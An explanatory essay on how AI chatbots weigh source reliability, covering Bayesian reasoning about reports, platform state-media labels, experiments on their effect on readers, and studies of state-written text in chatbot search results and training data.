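# How AI systems should judge the reliability of sources: ownership labels, track records and content checks

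## What makes a source reliable, and where AI systems have to judge it

A source's reliability is how much more strongly we should believe a claim because the source made it. A source can be a newspaper, a website, a social media account or a person, and it can be more reliable on some subjects than on others. Philosophers, judges and historians have long had to decide whom to believe. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now face the same task on a large scale, because chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude search the web, read what they find and write answers that cite some of it. One simple signal they can use is a state-affiliation label, which marks outlets that a government owns, funds or editorially controls. Each labeller defines the label a little differently, and a government's influence over an outlet affects some of its claims far more than others.

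### From a question to an answer

Suppose a dam collapses in a country where the government owns the largest broadcaster, and a few days later someone asks a chatbot what happened and whether people got out in time. The answer depends on judgements about sources at several points, most of which the user doesn't see.

The earliest point is the choice of training data, the text a language model learns from before anyone uses it. The collapse is too recent to be in that data, but the data does include the broadcaster, whatever others have written about it, and older reports about the dam. Developers shape the model's default assumptions about the broadcaster and the dam by choosing which outlets to include and how much of each.

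The model then either answers from this stored knowledge or searches the web. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,000 prompts to one model from each of the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825, so one chatbot may search for a question that another answers from memory.

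When a model does search, a search engine picks and ranks the pages the model can use. The engines behind these chatbots return few results, from about 5 per query on DeepSeek to about 14 on ChatGPT. In the donated conversations, ten domains supplied 21% of the results on ChatGPT and 32% on Grok. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results on both platforms but were absent from Claude's. Villagers' videos of the flood might therefore reach one chatbot but not another.

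Next, the system has to choose which of the returned pages to use. ChatGPT collected about 43 links per prompt and cited about four. The pages may also disagree. If a state broadcaster reports that the army evacuated the valley in time and a foreign news agency counts dozens missing, the system has to favour one version, give both or leave the point open.

The citations are only a partial record of where an answer came from, though readers may take them as complete. Amani and colleagues found that on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims rested on pages that the search had returned but the answer did not cite. At least another 15 to 20% matched no retrieved page and probably came from training data. These unmatched claims scored lowest for factual accuracy, at 2.84 out of 5, against 3.47 on ChatGPT for claims that the adjacent citation supported. Language models assigned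 the scores, so the size of the gap is approximate.

### Accuracy, slant, independence and popularity

People who call an outlet "reliable" may have any of four properties in mind. Accuracy is how often its claims turn out to be true. Political slant is a lean in what it covers and how it frames the facts. Editorial independence is its staff's freedom to decide what to publish without orders from an owner or funder. Popularity is the size of its audience, or the number of other sites that link to it.

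Accuracy, slant and independence can easily vary separately. An opposition newspaper may have a heavy slant, run the dam story on its front page for a month and get every casualty figure right. The state broadcaster may have no independence and still report train cancellations correctly. An independent local blogger may be careless. Slant and lack of independence do affect accuracy, but mostly on particular subjects, and often through omission, which a count of false statements would miss.

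Automated systems probably mistake popularity for accuracy more readily than any other property, because popularity is easy to measure. Amani and colleagues found that chatbots tend to cite more "authoritative" domains than their search results contain on average, but they measured authority with Tranco, which ranks websites by popularity. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 openly downloadable models pairs of conflicting reports, and all 13 tended to side with the newspaper with higher circulation or the account with more followers. A large audience may be some evidence of accuracy, since readers can leave an outlet that keeps misleading them, but they can also stay because it entertains them.

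### One outlet, three kinds of claim

Probability theory offers a way to state what a report is worth. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. The likelihood ratio of a report is the chance that the source would make it if the claim were true, divided by the chance that the source would make it if the claim were false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs on new evidence, then gives:

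posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Here "prior" means before the report and "posterior" means after it. A ratio of 1 leaves belief unchanged, however confident the report sounds.

Suppose the chatbot initially gives each of three claims about the dam a probability of 0.3, so the prior odds are 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. It then finds each claim on the state broadcaster's site. The percentages below are invented, but they follow the pattern one would expect from an outlet that protects its owner.

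| Claim | Chance of a report if true | Chance of a report if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: the flood has cut the railway to the coast | 90% | 30% | 3 | 0.56 |
| Flattering: the government evacuated the valley in time | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 0.33 |
| Embarrassing: the ministry ignored its inspectors' warnings | 30% | 1% | 30 | 0.93 |

For the railway, the posterior odds are 0.43 × 3, or about 1.29, which is a probability of 0.56. The evacuation story barely changes the probability, because the broadcaster would very likely have run it whether or not it was true. The story about the inspectors is the most convincing of the three, because the broadcaster suppresses most stories of that kind and has almost no reason to invent one.

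If the three kinds of claim are equally common, the broadcaster reports 70% of true claims and 37% of false ones overall, a ratio of about 1.9. Using that ratio as a single score for the outlet, in place of the three separate ratios, puts belief in every claim at 0.45. That is too high for the evacuation story and too low for the other two, especially the inspectors' warnings. Adjusting the score can't correct all three, because the errors run in opposite directions.

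In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann define reliability as r = 1 − q/p, where p is the chance of a report if the claim is true and q is the chance if it is false. A source that answers at random scores 0 and one that never reports a falsehood scores 1. The broadcaster scores 0.67 on the railway, 0.11 on the evacuation and 0.97 on the inspectors. In a footnote, they add that r measures reliability "with respect to the report in question" and leaves out how much a source fails to report. This omission matters for the dam. If the broadcaster stays silent about the inspectors, belief in the warnings falls only from 0.30 to 0.23, because it would probably have stayed silent either way. Its report of a scandal is strong evidence, but it is a poor source for finding scandals because it leaves many unreported.

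### Judging a speaker when one cannot judge the claim

A chatbot is not given the values of p and q. Philosophers have studied the human version of this problem as the problem of testimony, or belief based on another person's word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a "Vulnerability problem", in which the hearer seems to have no ground for the belief beyond the speaker's word, and reports that Plato and Locke both ranked testimony as an inferior source of belief for this reason.

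Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the arguments each expert gives, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He thought track records might be the best of these, because a claim that only an expert can assess today may be one that anyone can check later. For example, few people can calculate the date of a solar eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day.

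As evidence about interests, Goldman cited a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. The gap suggests that a favourable result from a company-sponsored study is weaker evidence than the same result from a nonprofit-sponsored one, and that an unfavourable result is probably stronger evidence, as with the broadcaster and the inspectors. It does not show which group was wrong, since companies may mostly pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well.

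Goldman's discussion of agreement between sources is the most technical part of the paper and perhaps the most useful for software that reads forty pages at a time. Suppose outlet X reports a claim and outlet Y then repeats it. The likelihood ratio for the pair is X's own ratio multiplied by a second factor, the chance that Y follows X when the claim is true divided by the chance that Y follows X when it is false. If Y reprints everything X publishes, both chances are 1, so the factor is 1 and Y's report adds no evidence. The factor is also 1 if Y reprints 40% of X's stories without regard to their truth. In the flooded railway example, a second outlet with its own reporter and the same ratio of 3 would raise belief from 0.56 to 0.79, while a hundred sites carrying the broadcaster's text would leave it at 0.56. Goldman allowed that Y can add evidence while drawing on X, provided Y examines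 X's reasons and would sometimes reject them.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea. But he disputes the general principle that dependent sources add nothing, and argues that Goldman's proof of it relies on an illegitimate assumption. The disagreement matters more for editors who choose what to republish than for verbatim copies, because an editor's choice may itself carry information.

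Formal models treat a source's reliability as unknown. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, built a model for scientific instruments in which a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, whose reports have no connection with the truth. The observer does not know which it is, so each report changes both their belief in the claim and their trust in the source. Suppose a claim has a prior of 0.3, the source has an even chance of being reliable, and a randomiser would confirm the claim half the time. One positive report raises belief in the claim to 0.56 but lowers the chance that the source is reliable from 0.5 to 0.375, because a reliable source would have confirmed the claim with a probability of only 0.3, compared with 0.5 for a randomiser. Experiments by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch support this model as a description of how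 people revise their trust. In two experiments, Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, found that people also combine the content of a message with the standing of its source when they judge arguments.

Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, contrast two ways of estimating a source's reliability. One compares the source's past claims with known outcomes. The other, which the formal models use, compares its reports with what the observer already believes. They simulated the Bovens–Hartmann model and a rival by the philosopher Erik Olsson, in which a source can also be a systematic liar, and concluded that neither solves the problem of building trust from nothing. When an observer updates on one report at a time, the order of the reports can change the final belief, which is hard to defend as rational. An AI system that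 rated outlets by their agreement with its training data would have the same faults. It would lower its rating of an outlet that was first to report a surprising truth, and if it had absorbed an error in training, it would also lower its rating of the sources that could correct it.

### When origin is a reason and when it is a fallacy

Logic textbooks warn against the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from. *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) gives an example. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public places, and the tobacco industry drew attention to that history when Western countries later considered their own bans. The case for a ban rests on what smoke does to lungs, and the evidence for that does not depend on trusting the Nazi government.

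Klement (2002) argues in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that it is sound to infer that a belief is probably true because a reliable process produced it. Inferring that a belief is false because an unreliable process produced it is usually unsound, since such a process will sometimes produce true beliefs. For example, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random is right half the time. The inference to falsehood would require a process that produces falsehoods more often than truths, and Klement thinks such processes are rare.

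In the odds formula, a worthless source has a likelihood ratio of 1, and only a ratio below 1 counts against a claim. Even the broadcaster's boast about the evacuation has a ratio slightly above 1. It is therefore a fallacy to conclude that a claim is false because state television reported it. The sound conclusion is that the report is almost no evidence, because state television would have reported the claim either way. This reasoning applies only to the broadcaster's word. If satellite images show the valley emptying the day before the collapse, the channel that first published them matters only for judging whether they are authentic.

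Four signals can help an AI system estimate the ratio, and they match Goldman's list fairly well. Ownership suggests what an outlet's interests are, and so on which subjects it has reason to slant its reporting. A track record is the history of an outlet's checked claims, including how it handled its errors. Network evidence shows which sites and accounts spread a story, and so whether ten reports rest on ten observations or one. Content verification tests the claim itself against independent evidence, whoever made it. Goldman's novice mostly could not do this, because the experts knew too much more, but a chatbot sometimes can if it is able to open the rail operator's timetable or the inspectors' original report.

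## State-affiliation labels: how they are assigned and what they do

Ownership is usually the first thing one can find out about an unfamiliar outlet. YouTube began labeling outlets by ownership in 2018, followed by Facebook and Twitter (now X) in 2020 and TikTok in 2022. Anyone who wants an AI system to use ownership this way has to decide, as those companies did, what evidence earns an outlet the label, who weighs that evidence, and what happens to the outlet afterwards. The companies made different choices. For example, the BBC qualifies for a notice under YouTube's rule, while Twitter's original rule exempted it by name.

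### What earns an outlet the label

YouTube bases its labels only on funding. According to YouTube's *Information panel providing publisher context*, a notice can appear below a video if a government funds the publisher behind the channel or if the publisher receives public money. The notice explains the funding and links to the publisher's Wikipedia page. YouTube says the notice is not a comment on the publisher's editorial direction or on government influence over it. Google (2019), YouTube's owner, described two wordings, one for publishers "funded in whole or in part" by a government and one for a "public broadcast service".

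In *Addressing Media Capture*, Hundley, Lee and colleagues (2023) drew on their work at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to explain the problems with a funding test. A good test should identify the outlets that a government really controls and no others, and different people applying it should reach the same answer. Funding does well on agreement, because two people can read the same accounts, but it does badly at identifying the right outlets. It includes broadcasters that have built firewalls against the government that funds them, and it misses outlets that governments influence by other means. In Argentina between 1998 and 2007, for example, newspapers that received more government advertising were less likely to run stories about official corruption, whichever party held office. On paper, those newspapers were private businesses with the state as one of their customers.

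Hundley and colleagues advise against assigning labels based on what an outlet publishes. An outlet that keeps a neutral tone but omits awkward stories would pass as independent, an independent paper that happens to agree with the government might be labelled, and the reviewer's own politics would affect the result. TikTok does consider content to some extent. *TikTok's state-affiliated media policy* (Erlich, 2023) describes how the company looks at an outlet's handling of matters of public interest involving the government, and at whether it has broken its own editorial guidelines.

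Most labellers look mainly at who owns the outlet, who appoints the people in charge, and what protects the newsroom from them. Twitter's August 2020 announcement, *New labels for government and state-affiliated media accounts*, defined state-affiliated media as outlets where the state has "control over editorial content through financial resources, direct or indirect political pressures", or control over production and distribution. The definition lists the means of control but sets no threshold for any of them.

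Meta's criteria are more detailed. *Labeling State-Controlled Media On Facebook* (Gleicher, 2020) lists the outlet's stated mission, its owners and board members, any government appointees in senior posts, its newsroom leadership, its editorial guidelines, its income, and its procedures for corrections and complaints. To avoid the label, an outlet must show at least that a law in its home country protects its independence, that it has working internal safeguards, and that a credible outside body has found that both operate in practice.

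The State Media Monitor, a project of the Media and Journalism Research Center, has the most explicit rules. Its *A Typology* assesses funding, governance and editorial control separately. An outlet counts as predominantly state-funded if direct state support makes up at least half its annual budget. The government counts as controlling governance if it owns a majority of the outlet or appoints most of the board on political grounds. Editorial control means that journalists cannot make editorial decisions independently, and the Monitor calls this the hardest of the three to assess.

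The three factors combine to give seven types of outlet. The government controls all three factors in State Controlled media and none in Independent Public media. Three other types keep their editorial freedom although the state funds them, manages them or does both. The remaining two types are "captured" outlets, where the government shapes the coverage without controlling all three factors. One of these types is publicly owned or managed, and the other is private. The latest count, in *Independent by Exception* (Dragomir, 2026), covers 588 entries in 168 jurisdictions. Governments, ruling parties or interests tied to the state control or have captured 493 of them (83.8%), and only 18 are Independent Public.

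The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that works on national security, drew up a list of state-aligned sources for *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), its study of which sources chatbots cite. The study uses "state-aligned" for media that repeat a government's agenda and lack editorial independence. FDD's regional experts judged every source by hand. The list has about 60 entries and mixes news outlets such as Xinhua, TASS and Al Jazeera with embassies, ministries and the text of China's constitution.

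### From a notice to a ban

Company staff make most of these decisions, usually with outside help. Meta consulted more than 65 experts before it started labeling outlets. TikTok relies on evidence that independent experts collect, according to its *State-Affiliated Media Advertisers*. Twitter, Meta and TikTok set up ways for outlets to appeal. The platforms differ more in what a label does than in how they define state affiliation.

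| Labeller | Test | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Government or public funding | A notice below the video |
| Twitter, 2020 to 2023 | State control over editorial content | A notice on the account and its posts, and no recommendation by the platform |
| Meta | Whole or partial editorial control by a government | A notice, a block on ads aimed at people in the US, and from 2022 lower ranking for Russian outlets |
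| TikTok | Editorial output or decisions subject to government control | A notice, and no advertising outside the outlet's home market |
| State Media Monitor | Funding, governance and editorial control | A published category with no penalty |
| European Union | Russian outlets, by name | A ban |
| FDD | Government agenda and no editorial independence | A proposal that AI companies label these outlets and rank them lower |

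A notice leaves readers to decide what to make of an outlet, while demotion, or lower ranking, changes what they see. Facebook's notice is cautiously worded. Rappler, a Philippine news site, reported that users who looked up government outlets there read only that Facebook thought a state might control some or all of their editorial decisions. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Meta demoted Russian state outlets worldwide, stopped them from advertising or earning money on its platforms, and asked users to confirm before sharing their links. Hundley and colleagues cite research by the analysis firm Graphika, which found that the outlets posted 43% less and that engagement with them fell by 80% from the year before. The war and government blocks in some countries probably contributed, but the drop was global.

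Twitter ran something like the reverse experiment in 2023. *State-controlled media experience sudden Twitter gains after unannounced platform policy change* (2023), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, examined accounts belonging to Russia's RT, China's CGTN and Iran's PressTV. Several had been losing followers since January and began to gain them around 29 March. On 6 April Twitter deleted its promise not to recommend such accounts, and about two weeks later it removed the labels. The accounts therefore grew for about three weeks with the labels still on, which suggests that demotion had been holding them back and that the labels alone had done little. The evidence is imperfect, since other RT and CGTN accounts kept shrinking and outsiders cannot inspect the ranking algorithm. But NPR, the American public radio network, confirmed that Twitter had deliberately stopped filtering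 government accounts. It also reported, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2023), that changes at Twitter had cut off much of the data researchers needed to track state media there.

The European Union went furthest, banning RT and Sputnik after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia then cut access to the BBC and Germany's Deutsche Welle, accusing them of systematically spreading false information. Hundley and colleagues count this among the drawbacks of harsh measures, which can give other governments an excuse for their own censorship.

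### Hard cases

The BBC would be labeled under a funding test because it is publicly funded, but not under a test of editorial control. Hundley and colleagues note that in the 1980s Margaret Thatcher, frustrated by its coverage of her government, launched a sweeping review of the corporation, without success. FDD also regards the BBC as editorially independent.

China's state broadcaster saw a double standard in Twitter's labels. CGTN's *Twitter labels China and Russia 'state-affiliated media' accounts* (2020) stressed that Twitter had not labelled the BBC or the US government-funded Voice of America. CGTN had an obvious interest in the comparison, but it is fair to ask labellers to apply the same test to friendly governments as to hostile ones. Voice of America shows why. When YouTube put a funding notice on its videos in 2018, the broadcaster objected that it had a "legislative firewall",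 according to WISH-TV's *Facebook to start labeling pages, posts from state-controlled media*. In early 2025 the Trump administration took direct control of Voice of America's parent agency, and State Media Monitor (2025) moved the agency down to State Controlled, the lowest category.

Twitter's 2020 policy on state-affiliation labels had exempted NPR by name, but in April 2023, six months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter labelled NPR "state-affiliated media". According to Brookings' *Twitter's NPR saga demonstrates the challenge of labeling media*, Senator Ron Wyden said that equating NPR with Russian and Chinese propaganda was an insult to a free press, while Republicans who had long wanted to end NPR's public funding welcomed the label. Twitter then labelled both NPR and the BBC "government funded", a tag based on funding rather than editorial control. NPR and PBS, the public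 television network, stopped using the platform. Around 21 April, Twitter dropped all the labels, including those on RT and CGTN.

The problem here was enforcement rather than the written definition, which constrains a labeller only if somebody can hold the labeller to it. X's help page still exempted the BBC and NPR by name in April 2024, a year after X removed the labels, and X's *State media* policy still uses the same definition to decide who may not buy advertisements.

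Al Jazeera is harder to classify. FDD calls it state-aligned propaganda on the grounds that a former emir of Qatar founded it, members of the ruling family run it, the Qatari government provides most of its money although it is formally a private foundation, and Freedom House, which rates political liberty around the world, classes Qatar's media as "Not Free". These are good reasons to expect government control, but the memo cites no direct evidence of it, such as an order to Al Jazeera's editors or a story they killed. MacSurfer carried a BuzzFeed News article in which Giles Trendle, the managing director of Al Jazeera English, attacked Facebook's planned labels as "a dangerous step to delegitimize credible journalism". His objection has the same weakness as CGTN's, since he was defending his employer.

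Under Meta's rule, Al Jazeera would have to prove its independence by producing a Qatari law that protects it and an outside finding that the law works. It would probably be more useful for an AI system to ask which claims Qatar's rulers care about. They have a strong interest in coverage of Qatar, a considerable interest in coverage of Gaza, where Qatar is a mediator, and only a slight interest in coverage of a flood in Peru.

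Turkey's Anadolu Agency is easier to label. The government funds it, and FDD's experts found that its editorial line represents the government's agenda. But a news agency also publishes many stories on football, earthquakes and exchange rates, and readers can't tell from the label whether those stories are accurate.

Tests based on formal ownership miss private outlets that a government has captured. *Hungary 2026* (2026), by CMPF, a research centre that monitors media freedom, reports that the governing party largely controlled even formally independent outlets. The State Media Monitor's typology counts nearly 500 Hungarian outlets that the government reportedly controls through a foundation believed to have links with the prime minister, although the state does not officially own them. The typology classifies a private outlet as captured only when there is evidence of persistent, systemic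 control, because politicians influence some private media almost everywhere. Collecting that evidence takes years of investigation.

After Hungary changed its government in 2026, the Monitor removed nine Hungarian entries, eight of them captured private outlets. These outlets no longer answer to the government in power, but many of the same people presumably still own and edit them, so their slant and accuracy may not have changed much.

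None of the criteria can be applied to a covert site, because it declares no owner, funder or editor to examine. FDD's list does include one example, the Pravda network, a collection of sites that republish Russian government material under seemingly independent names. Researchers identified it by tracing where its content came from, a form of network evidence that has little to do with ownership records.

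### The argument for using labels

FDD wants AI companies to build their own indexes of state-aligned media, label those outlets when a chatbot cites them, and rank them lower, especially where independent sources exist. It found state-aligned sources in 57% of the chatbot answers it collected. At *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), FDD's panel discussion of the memo, nobody in the exchanges about remedies asked for a ban. Joseph Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, favoured ranking the sites lower and labelling them, saying this "isn't censorship". The case for such an index rests on four claims: state control gives an outlet a motive to mislead, labels take little effort to apply, they work before an outlet has any track record, and their criteria are more objective than those for bias ratings.

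The claim about motive is the strongest, but it is true of only part of what an outlet publishes, since state media also announce new laws and warn of storms. Hundley and colleagues cite research in China which found that newspapers with less autonomy from Communist Party committees were more likely than freer local papers to report government corruption, even though their coverage favoured the government overall. This may be because a central authority finds it useful to expose local officials.

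A defender of labels can accept all this and reply that labels help a chatbot decide which claims to doubt. In the dam example from the previous section, a chatbot that did not know who owned the broadcaster might treat its evacuation story like its railway report, with a likelihood ratio of 3, and raise its belief from 0.30 to 0.56. Knowing the owner brings that down to 0.33. If the chatbot discarded everything the broadcaster published, it would stay at 0.30 on every claim, gaining very little on the evacuation story and losing the two more informative reports. This reply therefore supports telling the chatbot who owns an outlet. It gives much less support to demoting the outlet in search results, because a chatbot that reads only a handful of pages may never open a demoted one.

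Labelling an outlet takes much less work than checking each of its posts. DFRLab collected 146,666 original tweets by RT, CGTN and PressTV accounts in roughly the first fifteen weeks of 2023, which is more than 1,300 a day. No team of fact-checkers could keep up with that, but three labelling decisions, one per outlet, covered all of it. But the labellers' mistakes can harm other people. Hundley and colleagues warn that a wrong designation can undermine independent journalism and even endanger an outlet's staff. They add that in some countries state media are the only source of news about local events that affect people's lives, so demoting them may leave readers without that news. Labellers also apply simple rules inconsistently. AI Forensics' *Youtube moderation report* found that YouTube marked Euronews as funded by the European Union in some European countries but not in others, including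 Denmark and Greece.

Appeals reduce the first of these problems, and FDD's qualification that demotion matters most where independent sources exist partly addresses the second. A mistaken label also does less damage if it only adds a fact for the system to consider than if it hides the outlet.

A label can also be useful on the day a government launches a news outlet, before the outlet has a record of checked claims. But new outlets with something to hide don't declare their owners. Bodnar said at the FDD event that propagandists register new domains daily and pass old ones through mirror sites, so a fixed list soon goes out of date. He thought AI companies would have to work with researchers on a list that they update continually. That would help with known networks, but ownership labels still couldn't cover the time between a site's first day and its discovery.

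Declared outlets change too, though more slowly. Of the 574 entries the State Media Monitor mapped in both 2025 and 2026, six gained independent status and six lost it, or about 2% in a year. If that rate held, a list left unrevised for five years would be wrong about perhaps one outlet in ten. An outdated list would now be wrong about some large outlets, such as Polish Television, which regained independent status in 2025 after a change of government, and Voice of America, which lost it.

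FDD's most contested argument is about objectivity. It calls organisations that rate media for bias "ultimately subjective" but considers it far more straightforward to decide whether an outlet is state-aligned, based on government ownership, editorial independence and the home country's press freedom rating. FDD accepts that this still requires some judgement.

Ownership is usually a matter of record, but the label is supposed to establish editorial independence, which the State Media Monitor, a classifier of outlets since 2021, finds the hardest factor to assess. The press freedom rating is flawed because it gives every outlet in a country the same mark. FDD's list includes the *South China Morning Post* and Singapore's Channel News Asia alongside TASS and Press TV, with no grades to distinguish them. The memo does not report how often its experts agreed with one another, which would be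 the obvious test of objectivity.

The best reply is that labellers can break much of the judgement into factual questions, such as whether a statute exists and who appointed the board. Meta also requires an outside assessment, which guards against laws that exist only on paper. Voice of America's firewall passed the statutory check for years and then gave way quickly, and the people who updated their assessments caught the change. On this view, the criteria are more objective than a bias rating for outlets at the two ends of the scale, such as the BBC and Xinhua, but not much more so for those in the middle, such as Al Jazeera and the captured private press. A graded scheme like the Monitor's at least shows this uncertainty, unlike a yes-or-no list.

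Developers cannot leave the classification to the model either. When FDD's researchers gave Claude the list of sources from their study and asked which were state-aligned, it missed the Palestinian Authority's agency WAFA and even Iran's Press TV. It also named a Cuban agency that was not on the list.

### What labels did to human readers

The platforms expected a label to make readers more careful, and several groups of researchers tested whether it did. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* (Betzer, Booth and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of the tag as people actually saw it. In May 2022, the researchers showed 2,555 American adults 16 tweets each, one at a time. Six of the tweets, three true and three false, came from state media, and the researchers attributed all six to *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper with a neutral name that few Americans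 know.

Participants were randomly assigned to five groups. One group saw no tags. Three groups saw Twitter's small grey tag under the account name, which read "China state-affiliated media", "Serbia state-affiliated media" or "State-affiliated media". The fifth group saw a fact-check label on the false tweets. Everyone then rated the accuracy of each claim from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate).

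Average belief in the false state-media tweets was 1.92 without a tag, 1.96 with a state-media tag of any kind and 1.73 with a fact-check label. The 95% confidence interval for the tag's effect ran from a reduction of 0.03 points to an increase of 0.09, so the tag is very unlikely to reduce belief by anywhere near the 0.19 points that the fact-check label did. The tags also did not measurably change belief in the true tweets or trust in *Global Times*.

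The most likely explanation is that people did not notice the tags. In the three groups shown tags, between 14.6% and 31.3% of people correctly recalled seeing a state-media tag and nothing else, compared with 52.1% who recalled the fact-check. In the group shown no tags, 11% said they remembered one, so some of the correct answers were probably guesses. The China group was also shown a fact-check label by mistake, which may have lowered its figure. Participants were otherwise attentive, as 84.2% could pick out a tweet they had seen.

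Some of those who saw the tag may have misread it. About a third of participants said beforehand that they had a moderate amount or a great deal of trust in state-affiliated media. Among them, the China and Serbia tags raised belief in the false tweets by about 0.12 points. This analysis was unplanned, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it fits the idea that "state media" sounds official to some people.

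Earlier work had been more encouraging, and Betzer and colleagues attribute most of the difference to label design. Nassetta and Gross (2020), in *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign misinformation*, tested labels on YouTube videos from Russian state media. The labels worked best when superimposed on the video, where they were more visible than in YouTube's own placement. Even then visibility was a problem, since only 51% of people who saw a label could identify RT as state-funded, against just over 40% of those who saw none. Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Source alerts can reduce the harms of foreign disinformation*, used a red alert symbol with text below the tweet, which is much easier to notice than grey type. Both studies found that labels reduced belief in false content, but both dealt only with Russia and with election fraud, a subject on which Americans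 in 2020 had good reason to be wary of Russian media.

Two later studies help to separate the effect of a label's visibility from the effect of attitudes towards the country it names. Moravec and colleagues (2023), in *Countering state-controlled media propaganda through labeling*, found that Facebook's labels reduced engagement with state media posts only when users noticed them, and that they worked better for countries that people viewed negatively. Tao and Horiuchi (2023), in an unpublished manuscript, found that tags naming authoritarian states had no effect on perceived accuracy, while tags naming democracies made posts seem more accurate. Betzer and colleagues had expected the China tag to have a larger effect than the Serbia tag but found no difference. Their study was a poor test of that question, though, because most people overlooked the tags.

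*The effects of flagging propaganda sources on news sharing* (Liang et al., 2022) examined real behaviour on Twitter and found that sharing of Chinese state media appeared to fall after the tags were introduced. Twitter announced the tags on the same day it announced that it would stop recommending tagged accounts, so the fall may be due more to reduced visibility than to readers' caution. This would fit the renewed growth of RT's and CGTN's accounts in 2023, when their tags were still in place. The fall in sharing also doesn't establish that readers believed the outlets less, because people may share posts less when they see them less often, without doubting them more.

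Labels can also have side effects. Hundley and colleagues report that some users who would have posted critical comments under state media articles stay away once they see the label, so the remaining comments are friendlier to the outlet. They also describe "label fatigue", in which people who see too many notices stop reading them.

All of these experiments tested people, and their main finding does not carry over to AI systems. A tag that a developer places beside a search result is part of the text a language model processes, so the model does not overlook it. The model is more like the readers who noticed a prominent label, and those readers did adjust their beliefs, at least about Russia. But the tag has to reach the model. A notice that Facebook attaches to a post does not appear in the article on the outlet's own website, which is often the page a chatbot retrieves.

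The confusion over what "state media" means suggests how a model could go wrong. It could read the words as a mark of authority, as some participants seem to have done, or as proof of falsehood, which would be the genetic fallacy. A developer's tag can hold more detail than a grey line under a username. It could name the government, describe the kind of control and give the date of the assessment. The system could then compare that government's interests with the claim in question.

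## How state media reaches AI answers, and what audits measure

State media's material reaches AI answers through web search and through the text a model was trained on. A label on a search result helps only with the first route, and training text has usually lost its publisher's name by the time a model learns from it. The two routes therefore need different remedies, and researchers study them in different ways. For training data, they look for traces of state-written text in datasets and in models' answers. For web search, they mostly run audits, putting a fixed set of questions to several chatbots and scoring the answers. Two of the best-known audits seem to contradict each other, but both are probably right because the auditors counted different things. One found state-aligned media in more than half of chatbots' answers, and the other found that chatbots corrected state-backed falsehoods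 about three times in four.

### Training data: text without a publisher

In pretraining, the main stage of training, a developer feeds a language model an enormous amount of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, so that it predicts each next word better. The weights keep no dependable record of which website a sentence came from. If ten thousand sites carry a ministry's phrase, the model becomes more likely to produce it. Under Goldman's rule for dependent sources, a copy should not count if the copier checked nothing, but in pretraining every copy that the developer leaves in has some effect. A developer can use ownership labels to choose the training data, but can't apply them to the weights afterwards.

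In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this route in six studies, five of them about China. They called news that the Chinese state had written or selected "state-coordinated media" and assembled two collections of it. One held 530,694 newspaper articles based on central government scripts, and the other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas and shows officially approved news.

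They first looked for this material in CulturaX, an open training dataset drawn from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. CulturaX has about 189 million Chinese-language documents. The researchers counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with an article in their collections that one had probably copied the other, or both had copied a common original. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, 41 times the number that came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword, while documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

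Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain. The rest were elsewhere on the Chinese internet, where other people had reposted or reused the wording, so a filter based on a list of state outlets would have missed nearly nine in ten. Comparing texts, as the researchers did, would catch far more, but it requires already having the state's scripts.

The developers of ChatGPT and Claude do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised phrases from state-coordinated articles. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished these articles from other Chinese web text, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced something very close to the other ten. Depending on the model, it did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the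 rest of the Chinese web. This is good evidence that the models had seen the wording, but it doesn't show that they had seen it on a state outlet's site. The results also can't be used to estimate how much state text was in the training data, because the researchers chose the phrases a model would be most likely to have memorised.

Only one of the six studies changed the training data and measured the effect. The researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13b, a small, publicly available model that had learned from very little Chinese text, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One version was trained on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. All versions then received the same training in following instructions, in English. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 political prompts with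 those of the model without the extra Chinese text, and picked the answer more favourable to the Chinese government. After only 6,400 scripted articles, GPT-4o picked the retrained model's answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text shifted answers in the same direction, but less strongly.

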